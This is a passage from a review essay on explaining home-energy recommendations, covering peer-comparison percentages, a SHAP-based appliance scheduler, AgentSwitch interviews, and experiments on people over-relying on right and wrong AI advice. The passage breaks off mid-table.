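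The percentage is much weaker evidence that the measure is worth doing. Installing solar panels and turning off the oven ten minutes early have similar difficulties, 1.49 and 1.55, so the user in the table would see 38% for the panels and 37% for the oven. The researchers list savings of 2,000 kWh a year for the panels and 10 kWh for the oven habit. The panels also require a large investment, while the oven habit costs nothing. The same user would see 72% for the night-time tariff, although a household that uses most of its electricity by day could pay more on that tariff.

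People care about these differences. In the first survey for *Understanding Home Energy Saving Recommendations*, about 650 people each judged five of 181 common tips. When asked why they would reduce their energy use, 84% named cost and 48% the environment. Median approval, meaning that people wanted to receive the tip, was nearly 80% for tips that cost nothing and 67% for expensive ones. People accepted tedious jobs such as sealing gaps around doors, but fewer than half approved of watching less television. The Rasch model combines money, effort and inconvenience into one difficulty, so its percentages don't show a household which of these a tip involves.

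The 110 people in the follow-up survey saw savings estimates based on their own appliances, and those who refused a tip explained why. One person, asked to prop the fridge door open for less time, replied that "a penny a month is not enough for me to change". Among those who refused to seal air leaks, 67% said that they rented or did not own their home. These are good reasons to refuse, and the first person could give theirs only because they had seen the savings estimate. If they had instead been told that 78% of more experienced households were careful with the fridge door, they might have complied to save a penny a month. The survey did not check whether people who accepted a tip followed it.

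Starke and colleagues concede that such persuasion may be somewhat paternalistic, but argue that the user benefits from a lower bill and a better environment. They also warn designers to consider whether copying others could harm a user, and suggest that the risk is smaller when the recommendations already fit the person. In Saving Aid, though, "fit" mostly means that the difficulty is right for the user, so solar panels can count as an excellent fit for a household with a shaded roof.

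How useful the percentages are depends largely on who chooses the comparison group. In the experiment, users could compare measures because they saw the percentage for every one in their list, including the low ones, and they mostly passed over those below 20%. A company that wanted to sell solar panels could calculate all three percentages, show only the highest, and leave out any below 60%. Each statement would still be true, but users could no longer judge from a high percentage how the measure compared with the rest.

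People who visit Saving Aid because they want to save energy need persuasion less than they need help finding the measures that save the most. The kWh score should have given that help, but it had no detectable effect in the peer study. The list was already sorted by savings, so the score added little, and users can't work out from a score of 80 out of 100 how much their bill will fall. A peer percentage would be most useful to them beside the saving and the cost. The advice could include, for example, "Low-flow showerheads save about 400 kWh a year. About 65% of households that do as much as yours have them." The first sentence lets users decide whether the measure is worth the effort, and the second may persuade them that it is manageable.

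## Appliance schedules: accurate forecasts and simplified explanations

Most of Saving Aid's measures work at any time of day, but load shifting depends on the hour. To recommend an hour, a system needs tomorrow's electricity prices and an estimate of when the person will be free to start the appliance. It can look up the prices, but it has to forecast when the person will be free, and that forecast may determine the recommended hour without the person knowing.

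*An explainable multi-agent recommendation system for energy-efficient decision support in smart homes* (Zharova, Boer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for dishwashers, washing machines and tumble dryers, first presented at a workshop in 2022. It builds on an earlier recommender described in *Utility-Based Context-Aware Multi-Agent Recommendation System for Energy Efficiency in Residential Buildings* (Riabchuk, Hagel and colleagues, 2022). Using prices and past usage, Riabchuk and colleagues calculated that most of the households in their data could cut costs by 18% or more.

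### How the system picks an hour

The program is divided into modules, which the researchers call agents:

- The Preparation Agent turns raw meter readings into inputs for the others.
- The Price Agent supplies the electricity price for each of the next 24 hours.
- The Availability Agent estimates, for each hour, the probability that the user will be available.
- The Usage Agent estimates the probability that the household will use each appliance that day.
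- The Load Agent works out how much electricity each appliance typically draws during a run.
- The Recommendation Agent combines the results.

The Recommendation Agent excludes appliances that the household probably won't use and hours when the user probably won't be available. It then picks the cheapest remaining hour to start the appliance. If the probabilities are too low, it recommends nothing. Zharova and colleagues added a seventh module, the Explainability Agent, which calculates how much each input contributed to a forecast. The Recommendation Agent uses these results to write a reason for each recommendation, accompanied by a chart.

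The data came from 20 British households, whose meters took a reading every eight seconds between 2013 and 2015. The meters did not record who was at home, so the researchers counted a user as available when the household was running an appliance that needs a person to operate it, such as a washing machine. Someone at home would count as unavailable if no such appliance was running.

### How good the forecasts are

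Riabchuk and colleagues made their forecasts with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Zharova and colleagues tried more complex models and added weather data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for the dishwasher is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen day when the machine ran than to a randomly chosen day when it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

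| Model | Availability, with weather | Dishwasher use, without weather | Dishwasher use, with weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.836 | 0.676 | 0.684 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.842 |
| XGBoost | 0.852 | 0.710 | 0.922 |
| Random forest | 0.859 | 0.715 | 0.929 |

A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. XGBoost also combines many trees. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate contribution from each input, so people can inspect each contribution directly.

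The comparison probably comes from a single home, because its XGBoost figures match those for household 3 in the workshop paper. The researchers chose the random forest and tested it on ten households, where its AUC averaged 0.812 for availability and 0.918 for appliance use. In one household, the AUC for availability was only 0.675.

Surprisingly, weather data improved the dishwasher forecast as much as the tumble dryer forecast. Rain might well lead people to use a dryer, but the paper doesn't explain why weather would help predict dishwasher use. Temperature, humidity and wind together might identify individual days, so a flexible model could memorise what happened on those days instead of learning a habit. If so, the system would forecast less well in a real home than these scores suggest.

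### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Nobody can work out the reason for a forecast by reading hundreds of decision trees, so the Explainability Agent uses feature attribution, which divides the forecast among its inputs. Its method, SHAP, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) and adapts Shapley values, a way of dividing credit in game theory.

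SHAP starts with the model's average forecast and adds the inputs one at a time. An input's contribution is the amount by which the forecast changes when that input joins the others. Because this amount can depend on which inputs came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the forecast when the model is given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

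In a constructed example with two inputs, a user's average forecast availability is 30%. The forecast rises to 50% if the model receives only the fact that the user ran an appliance yesterday, to 40% if it receives only the fact that the hour is 1 p.m., and to 70% if it receives both. Yesterday's use adds 20 points when it is included first and 30 when it is included second, so its contribution is the mean, 25 points. The hour adds 10 points when included first and 20 when included second, so its contribution is 15 points. Adding both contributions to the average forecast gives 30 + 25 + 15 = 70%.

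With 20 inputs, the sum for each input would cover 524,288 sets S, so software usually approximates it or uses a faster method designed for trees. Common approximations assume that the inputs are independent, but in household data they often aren't. For example, the system's inputs include the user's availability over the last 24, 48 and 72 hours. These periods overlap, so the way SHAP divides credit among them is partly arbitrary.

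### A perfect score for fidelity

Zharova and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a forecast by fitting a simple linear model to similar cases. They scored each method on fidelity, meaning how closely the method's predictions matched those of the forecasting model. For the random forest, LIME scored 0.976 on availability and 0.799 on appliance use. SHAP scored exactly 1 on both tasks for every model they tested.

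SHAP's perfect score follows from how the method works, although the researchers treat it as a reason to choose SHAP. The average forecast and the contributions must add up to the forecast being explained, even if that forecast is worthless. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME's scores are also hard to interpret. Its predictions for one model, AdaBoost, were off by only 0.031 on average, yet its fidelity was 0.593, because many of AdaBoost's forecasts lay close to the 0.5 cutoff, where a tiny error could put LIME's prediction on the wrong side.

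The score applies to the full set of contributions, which users never see. The system separates weather inputs from the rest, and the Recommendation Agent builds its sentences from the top two in each group. These four contributions alone no longer add up to the forecast, and the researchers did not score the sentences for fidelity.

### The message a household would receive

Zharova and colleagues' slides for the 2022 workshop include a sample message that recommends starting the dishwasher "tomorrow at 12:00 a.m.", which would save 8.73% compared with the predicted start at 10 a.m. According to the message, the user will probably run the dishwasher because they used it on the last two days, and will be available because they were available during the last day.

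The accompanying chart shows "Hour = 12", while the text gives midnight as the time to start the machine. If the system numbers the hours from 0 to 23, 12 means noon, and the advice would be wrong by twelve hours even if the forecast were right and the fidelity score perfect.

The message also contains the sentence "The weather conditions support that recommendation." The model used wind speed, dew point and similar readings to predict what the household would do, but many readers would take the sentence to mean that wind or sunshine will make electricity cheaper or greener. They would end up with much the same false belief as the householder in the first section who was told about wind power at night, even though the weather was one of the model's inputs. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study with 316 participants, calls explanations "leaky" when people draw unsupported conclusions from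 them, and tries to correct those conclusions through conversation.

The saving is also hard to judge as a percentage. On a cycle that costs 80p, 8.73% is 7p.

Zharova and colleagues conclude that their explanations make people more inclined to save energy, but they had not yet tested the explanations on users. They base their claim that explanations raise acceptance on the office experiment by Sardianos and colleagues, which had eight participants. They plan to test the system in selected households through Home Assistant, an open-source smart home platform.

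### One recommendation, explained three ways

In this hypothetical example, a dishwasher draws 1.8 kW for 1.5 hours, so a cycle uses 2.7 kWh, far more than the 0.73 kWh of the eco programme priced earlier. For simplicity, the price stays the same throughout a cycle. The household usually starts the machine at 7 p.m. The system ignores any hour when the user's forecast availability is below 50%.

| Start | Price per kWh | Cost of the cycle | Forecast availability |
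|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 14p | 37.8p | 10% |
| 1 p.m. | 22p | 59.4p | 70% |
| 7 p.m. | 32p | 86.4p | 90% |

The system recommends 1 p.m., which saves 27p compared with 7 p.m.

A full explanation might read: "You will probably run the dishwasher tomorrow, because you ran it on each of the last two days. A cycle would cost 86p at 7 p.m., 59p at 1 p.m. and 38p at 11 a.m. We ruled out 11 a.m. because we estimate only a 10% chance that you will be available then, and we need at least 50%. The chance for 1 p.m. is 70%, mostly because you ran an appliance yesterday and often run one at that hour. We chose 1 p.m. because it was the cheapest of the remaining hours."

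An explanation based on price alone is much shorter: "Run the dishwasher at 1 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. Electricity will be 10p per kWh cheaper, so you will save 27p."

A one-sentence version can include both considerations: "1 p.m. is the cheapest hour when you are likely to be available."

Suppose the householder normally spends her mornings at the office but is working from home tomorrow. If the explanation mentions only price, she will probably start the machine at 1 p.m. The explanation is true, but she misses a further saving of 21.6p because she doesn't know that the system ruled out 11 a.m. on the assumption that she would be out. The one-sentence version gives her a chance to notice that the assumption is wrong. It would also help someone with a delay timer, who doesn't need to be in the kitchen when the machine starts.

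The mistake could also reinforce itself. When she starts the dishwasher at 1 p.m., the meter records her as available then but does not show that she was home at 11. If the system keeps learning from these readings, its next forecast will favour 1 p.m. even more strongly.

### Whether users need the true reason

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that the true reason is not always the best one to give. They posted it in 2026 but probably wrote it around 2018, the date of its newest reference. They classify explanations along three dimensions, illustrated here with the constructed dishwasher example.

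| Dimension | Possible values | Dishwasher examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source | *Post-hoc rationalisation* comes from outside the decision process. *Introspective* explanations come from the process itself. | "Lunchtime is handy for chores." / "1 p.m. was the cheapest hour above our 50% limit." |
| Depth | *Attribute* explanations cover the inputs to a decision. *Model* explanations also cover how training produced the model. | "Your recent appliance use counted." / "We learned your routine from last spring's readings." |
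| Scope | *Justification* covers particular decisions. *Teaching* covers how the system behaves in general. | "Why 1 p.m. tomorrow?" / "We never suggest hours when you rarely use appliances." |

Sheh and Monteath also distinguish attribute explanations that name the inputs from those that explain how the system used them. Zharova and colleagues' sample message mostly names inputs. A user learns that the weather affected the forecast, but not what kind of weather would have changed it.

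Sheh and Monteath want introspective explanations for investigations and compliance checks, since an investigator who receives a merely plausible reason may fix the wrong fault. For everyday user experience, they write that when a service robot does something surprising, it may be better to give an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept than the true one. They require this explanation to account for the robot's behaviour plausibly enough wherever the user is likely to see it.

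That is reasonable for a robot that takes the long way round a building, because the user only wants to stop being puzzled. The householder has to decide what to do, and she bases that decision partly on the reason she is given. If she believes the recommended hour depends only on price, she will expect the advice to hold until prices change. But it stops applying when her routine changes, which she can't learn from a false or incomplete reason.

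Sheh and Monteath raise part of this objection themselves. They warn that post-hoc explanations are a poor guide to how a system will behave in new cases, and that users may be unable to tell them from introspective ones. The price-only explanation works on an ordinary weekday but fails on an unusual one, when the householder most needs to judge the advice for herself.

### Models simple enough to explain themselves

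In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that designers should build models people can understand directly, so that they don't have to choose between a true explanation and a readable one. Rudin writes mainly about courts, hospitals and similar settings, where a wrong decision does far more harm than a badly timed dishwasher cycle, but several of the arguments also apply to appliance schedules.

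Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can give a false reason. Rudin describes models that predict whether a person will be arrested again from their age and criminal record, without using race. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, a separate explanation could match the predictions well while naming race as the cause.

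Rudin also points out that people often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account, but some may not realise that the program hasn't already done so. Similarly, the householder who is working from home knows where she will be tomorrow, but she can't correct the forecast unless she knows that the recommendation depends on it.

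People usually defend complex models as more accurate. Lundberg and Lee accept that a simple model is its own best explanation, but say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires sacrificing interpretability, especially for tables of meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to find and correct errors in the data.

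Zharova and colleagues' results partly support this. For availability, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.854 and the random forest 0.859, a negligible difference. For dishwasher use, the gap was larger, at 0.842 against 0.929. The researchers tuned the other models' settings but not the explainable boosting machine's, because it took too much computing time. Tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

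The usage forecast determines whether the user gets a message, which someone with an empty dishwasher can ignore. The availability forecast helps set the recommended hour, which is what the user needs explained. For that forecast, the simpler model was almost as good.

A simple model doesn't guarantee a useful reason. Sheh and Monteath note that a decision tree can represent a plain diagonal boundary only by breaking it into many small rules, which are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. An explainable boosting machine that relies on dew point would show exactly how dew point affected the forecast, but most householders would understand the forecast no better. Designers would also have to choose inputs that people recognise, or ask users when they are free.

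The system's final step needs no such replacement, because a designer can state its rule accurately in one sentence, whatever model produced the forecasts. The system picks the cheapest hour in which forecast availability is above the limit. Users need to know that this choice depends partly on a guess about their plans, but the details of how the model arrived at 70% are unnecessary, because users know their own plans better than the model can predict them.

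### What ten households said about AgentSwitch

Fischer, Ramchurn and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending Energy Tariffs and Load Shifting Based on Smart Household Usage Profiling*, tested AgentSwitch, a website that gave people advice based on their own electricity use. It used three months of readings to estimate a household's annual consumption, compare tariffs and detect appliance runs that could be moved to the night. It could not reliably tell whether a run came from the dishwasher, the washing machine or the dryer. Ten people from different households tried the site and were interviewed. Five were colleagues of the researchers and five were friends of friends, so they may have judged the site more favorably than strangers would.

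The site found a cheaper tariff for nine of the ten participants, with savings of £35 to £391 a year. Those on Economy 7 could save a further £26 to £110 by moving 20% of their use to the night. All ten said they would use the site again, but load shifting did not appeal to everyone. One man was reluctant to run appliances at night "because of risk of them going up in flames", which he said had happened to people he knew. He preferred to run them by day "even if it costs us an extra 30 pounds a year". A woman who would have needed to buy a timer thought the saving wasn't worth the trouble, and wondered what her family would say if she cooked dinner at night.

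These are sound reasons to refuse, and they concern money, effort and safety. Better information about the forecasting model would not have answered them.

AgentSwitch offered explanations on demand, including where its data came from and how it had calculated its figures. When the researchers asked whether this was clear, none of the ten participants mentioned these explanations. They referred instead to the earlier study in which the researchers had recorded their electricity use. One trusted the figures "because I watched it being recorded", and another said she might have been slower to trust the site without that experience.

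A faithful account of the calculation may still be useful to some lay users, since one participant did check the figures. The man who worried about fire saw that the site's estimate of his annual bill was about £200 lower than his supplier's. He compared the site's cost breakdown with his paperwork and found that the night-time figures were almost identical and nearly all the difference was in the daytime ones. A single total would not have shown him this. He could check the breakdown because it was in pounds and he had a bill to compare it with, but he could not have checked a SHAP value for wind speed in this way.

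Participants also felt differently about advice and automatic control. One wouldn't bother to switch supplier to save £50 a year, but said even £10 would be worth it if a system did the work. Another would accept automatic switching only if the system notified him and asked for his approval each time. A third rejected the idea because the site had "discredited itself" with savings figures the participant believed were wrong. The study recorded only what people said they would do, so it can't show how many followed the advice.

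### Tests of shorter and more accurate explanations

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much accuracy an explanation can lose before it stops helping. The 200 participants, about a third of whom had a technical background, saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among similar bumps. A coloured highlight marked the part of the curve behind the AI's decision. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback.

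One group saw highlights in exactly the right place. For the other groups, the researchers moved the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part of the curve.

| Accuracy of the highlight | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two least accurate highlights had learned almost nothing about how the AI decided. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret, and small inaccuracies may do little harm. The result supports the objection to Sheh and Monteath, since people given a sufficiently inaccurate explanation can't predict what the system will do next. But even with perfect highlights, most participants could not describe the rule, perhaps because the highlights showed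 them where to look but not what to look for.

Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood, matched their actual performance only when the highlights were fully accurate. Asking people whether a simplified explanation helped is therefore a risky way to judge it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people reported greater understanding and trust when a language model added a written explanation to charts of an AI's decision. Both increases were statistically reliable, but a fluent text could raise perceived understanding and trust whether or not it was accurate.

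People tend to prefer short explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) asked people to compare explanations of why a meeting had been scheduled for a particular time. They preferred explanations that cited two attendees' preferences to those that cited three, and the preference was much stronger when the alternative cited four. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites an older experiment in which longer explanations slowed down its 100 participants and left them less satisfied.

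However, other qualities of an explanation may matter more to people than its length. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examined explanations of what would have to change for an AI to give a different answer. Satisfaction depended mainly on whether people found the change feasible, trusted the explanation and considered it complete. Complexity mattered relatively little. A householder might therefore put up with an extra clause about her availability if it made the advice easier to use.

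Another option is to let users choose how complex an explanation is. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 16 people used a slider to set the complexity of a language model's answers, and 13 appreciated the flexibility. When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon and most also wanted less information. For a dishwasher recommendation, a slider would be safe only if even the simplest explanation mentioned the availability forecast.

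A system can also keep an explanation short by answering only the user's question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation for programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals: full explanations, and ones that give only the reason the program chose one option over another. In an example about getting coffee, the full explanation had six parts and the contrastive one had two. The reduction was clearest for long explanations. If a householder asks "Why not 11 a.m.?", the system can answer "Because we expect you to be out." If she will be at home, she can then tell the system.

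## Experiments in which the advice is sometimes wrong

The householder who was working from home had to reject the system's advice to do better than it. A study that counts acceptances would record her refusal as a failure and any acceptance of bad advice as a success. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that an explanation helped people or that it misled them.

To tell which, researchers have to know whether each piece of advice was right. The possible outcomes are:

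| | The user follows it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Home energy advice is right only if it suits the household. Someone who declines to run an appliance at 2 a.m., when electricity is cheap, because they fear a fire is not under-relying on the system, although a researcher who looked only at prices might conclude that they are.

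Suppose a supplier sends the 2 a.m. dishwasher message to 100 households. It suits 60 of them, which are on Economy 7 and don't mind running the machine at night. It is wrong for the other 40, which pay a single rate. The supplier tries a plain message and a more persuasive one, with these invented results:

| | Plain message | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it, of the 60 it suits | 42 | 48 |
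| Followed it, of the 40 it does not suit | 12 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate | 54% | 72% |
| Households that decided well | 70 | 64 |

Acceptance rises by 18 percentage points, but six more households make a bad decision. This result depends on how often the advice is right. If the advice suited 90 of the 100 households and people responded at the same rates, the number deciding well would rise from 70 to 76. The persuasive message raises compliance by 10 percentage points where the advice is right and by 30 where it is wrong, so it increases the number of good decisions only if the advice is right more than three-quarters of the time.

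### Agreement with right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would improve their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by copying all its answers.

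For their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Each version of the experiment had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or a short argument.

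The explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On beer reviews and test questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. On book reviews, however, explanations improved decisions when the AI was wrong. Without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and they may have learned from its obvious mistakes to rely on it less.

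Language models explain their answers by default and can make a wrong answer sound well supported. This matters for home energy because some newer assistants use language models to plan appliance schedules. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

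| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They improved the overall score slightly, but sources alone improved it more and also reduced over-reliance.

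Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and a more practical decision. They asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the verdicts were right. People followed right verdicts 74.6% of the time with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time with explanations, compared with 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

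Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Seeing these partial verdicts led people to accept more of the model's right verdicts (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but reject fewer of its wrong ones (35.8%, down from 41.9%). When the two partial verdicts agreed, people took this as proof that the model was right, although the researchers had arranged the examples so that it was no more accurate in those cases.

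Even the most successful group in this study decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by accepting all of the model's advice. About two-thirds of all rejections were of correct advice, so rejecting advice isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. However, the car buyers had much the same information as the model, whereas a householder often has more.

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations brought no further gain over the AI's prediction alone. People do have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

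### Explanations with no content

An explanation may persuade people without informing them. "We recommend 2 a.m. because it is the best time for your dishwasher" sounds like a reason but only repeats the recommendation. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*. The idea comes from social psychology, where people were more likely to grant a request that came with a justification, even an empty one.

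In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave thirty users of a food recommendation program no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. With only about ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how much people said they trusted the program, which may differ from how they would act on bad advice.

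A larger experiment measured what people had learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming their state pension. They all practised on ten cases and saw the correct answers. One group also received useful explanations, another received empty ones, and a third received none. Everyone then worked through ten more cases without help, earning a bonus for accuracy. The group given useful explanations earned significantly more than either of the others, and empty explanations were no better than none. Yet people found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying.

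Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people to follow advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some participants "bogus" explanations that were plausible but not faithful. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of those given bogus explanations followed the AI. People may be harder to persuade about songs, on which they already have opinions, than about pensions or electricity tariffs.

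### The cost of checking advice

If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the advice if checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

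The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the main comparison also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no detectable difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25-by-25 mazes too. Tracing the highlighted path saves a lot of searching in a large maze, but in a small one it takes nearly as long as finding the way out.

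In follow-up experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check. A path highlighted on the maze is easy to follow, but with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", the reader has to work out each step. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

The highlighted path works because it contains evidence about whether the answer is right. Kim and colleagues found the same benefit by accident. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026)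 uses the term "verifiability" for how well a justification helps someone judge whether an answer is correct.

Links to sources also make advice easier to check, but many people ignore them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did could find real pages with mostly accurate information, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources. Links to poor sources might have done more harm than good, since some participants found an answer more credible just because it had links.

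Giving people the arguments against the advice as well as those for it also makes the advice easier to check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates saw a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves.

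| What came with the answer | Accepted when it was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Arguments on both sides gave the best result for wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each. The gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is therefore about seven judgements, and the main text reports no significance tests. According to the abstract, the model's written reasoning made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, but in the paper's own figures acceptance rose only for right answers.

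Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments seemed most informative to them, with 83% rated helpful, compared with only 56.5% of the written reasoning. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could have matched how the AI reached its answer only by luck.

For a dishwasher, the case against the advice might read "You will save nothing if you are on a single rate." A general warning that the system can make mistakes would probably help less, because it gives people a reason to doubt all the advice without showing which piece is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least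 some cases but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### Learning from what happens next

A household that receives energy advice repeatedly might learn from the results when to ignore it. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines repeated advice in a computer game. Players drove a taxi around a grid, earning 10 points for each passenger they dropped off and losing a point for each step they drove empty. At every step, the software predicted where passengers would be waiting and recommended a move.

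ADESSE, the researchers' method of explaining these recommendations, combines a map of demand with arrows showing the recommended move from each square. Players can also see which inputs contributed most to a forecast. The researchers compared ADESSE with LIME, the method from the appliance study that fits a simple model to similar cases. LIME produced five maps at each step, showing how different inputs had influenced the advice.

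Each of the 28 participants played twelve steps with each kind of explanation. With ADESSE, they chose their moves 27% faster and rated the explanations more highly. They also earned more points, 98.2 against 90.2. The abstract presents this as an established gain, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study had no group without explanations and no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether ADESSE helped players recognise a bad recommendation.

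The game also illustrates why it can be hard to learn from experience whether advice is good. A driver may follow good advice and find no passenger, or follow bad advice and get lucky. Players also never see what they would have earned by driving somewhere else. Similarly, a household that follows energy advice never sees what its bill would have been if it had ignored the advice.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested directly how much people learn from outcomes. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from a language model on five of them. About half discussed each question with the model, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The model was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against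 an answer that the student had got right and felt confident about.

| After the first four conversations | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| The student did not | 38% | 48% |

These figures are for the students who had conversations. Those who learned the correct answers became much warier of the model that had been wrong. Without that feedback, its record made no reliable difference. Feedback also had a drawback, since a good record gave students a reason to trust the model but didn't help them spot its next mistake. Two-thirds of those who had seen it get four questions right then let it talk them out of a correct answer.

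### What a household can check

No published home-energy study appears to have given people deliberately wrong advice and measured whether they rejected it. Cena, Gena and colleagues (2023) come fairly close in *From psychological traits to safety warnings*. They found that detailed, easily understood explanations of security risks influenced people's choice of smart-home rules more than simple warnings did. But a risky rule differs from a wrong statement about a tariff, so the rest of this section is inferred from experiments on other topics.

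Energy messages make claims that differ greatly in how easily a household can check them:

| Claim | When the household can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| "The room is empty." | At once | Look around |
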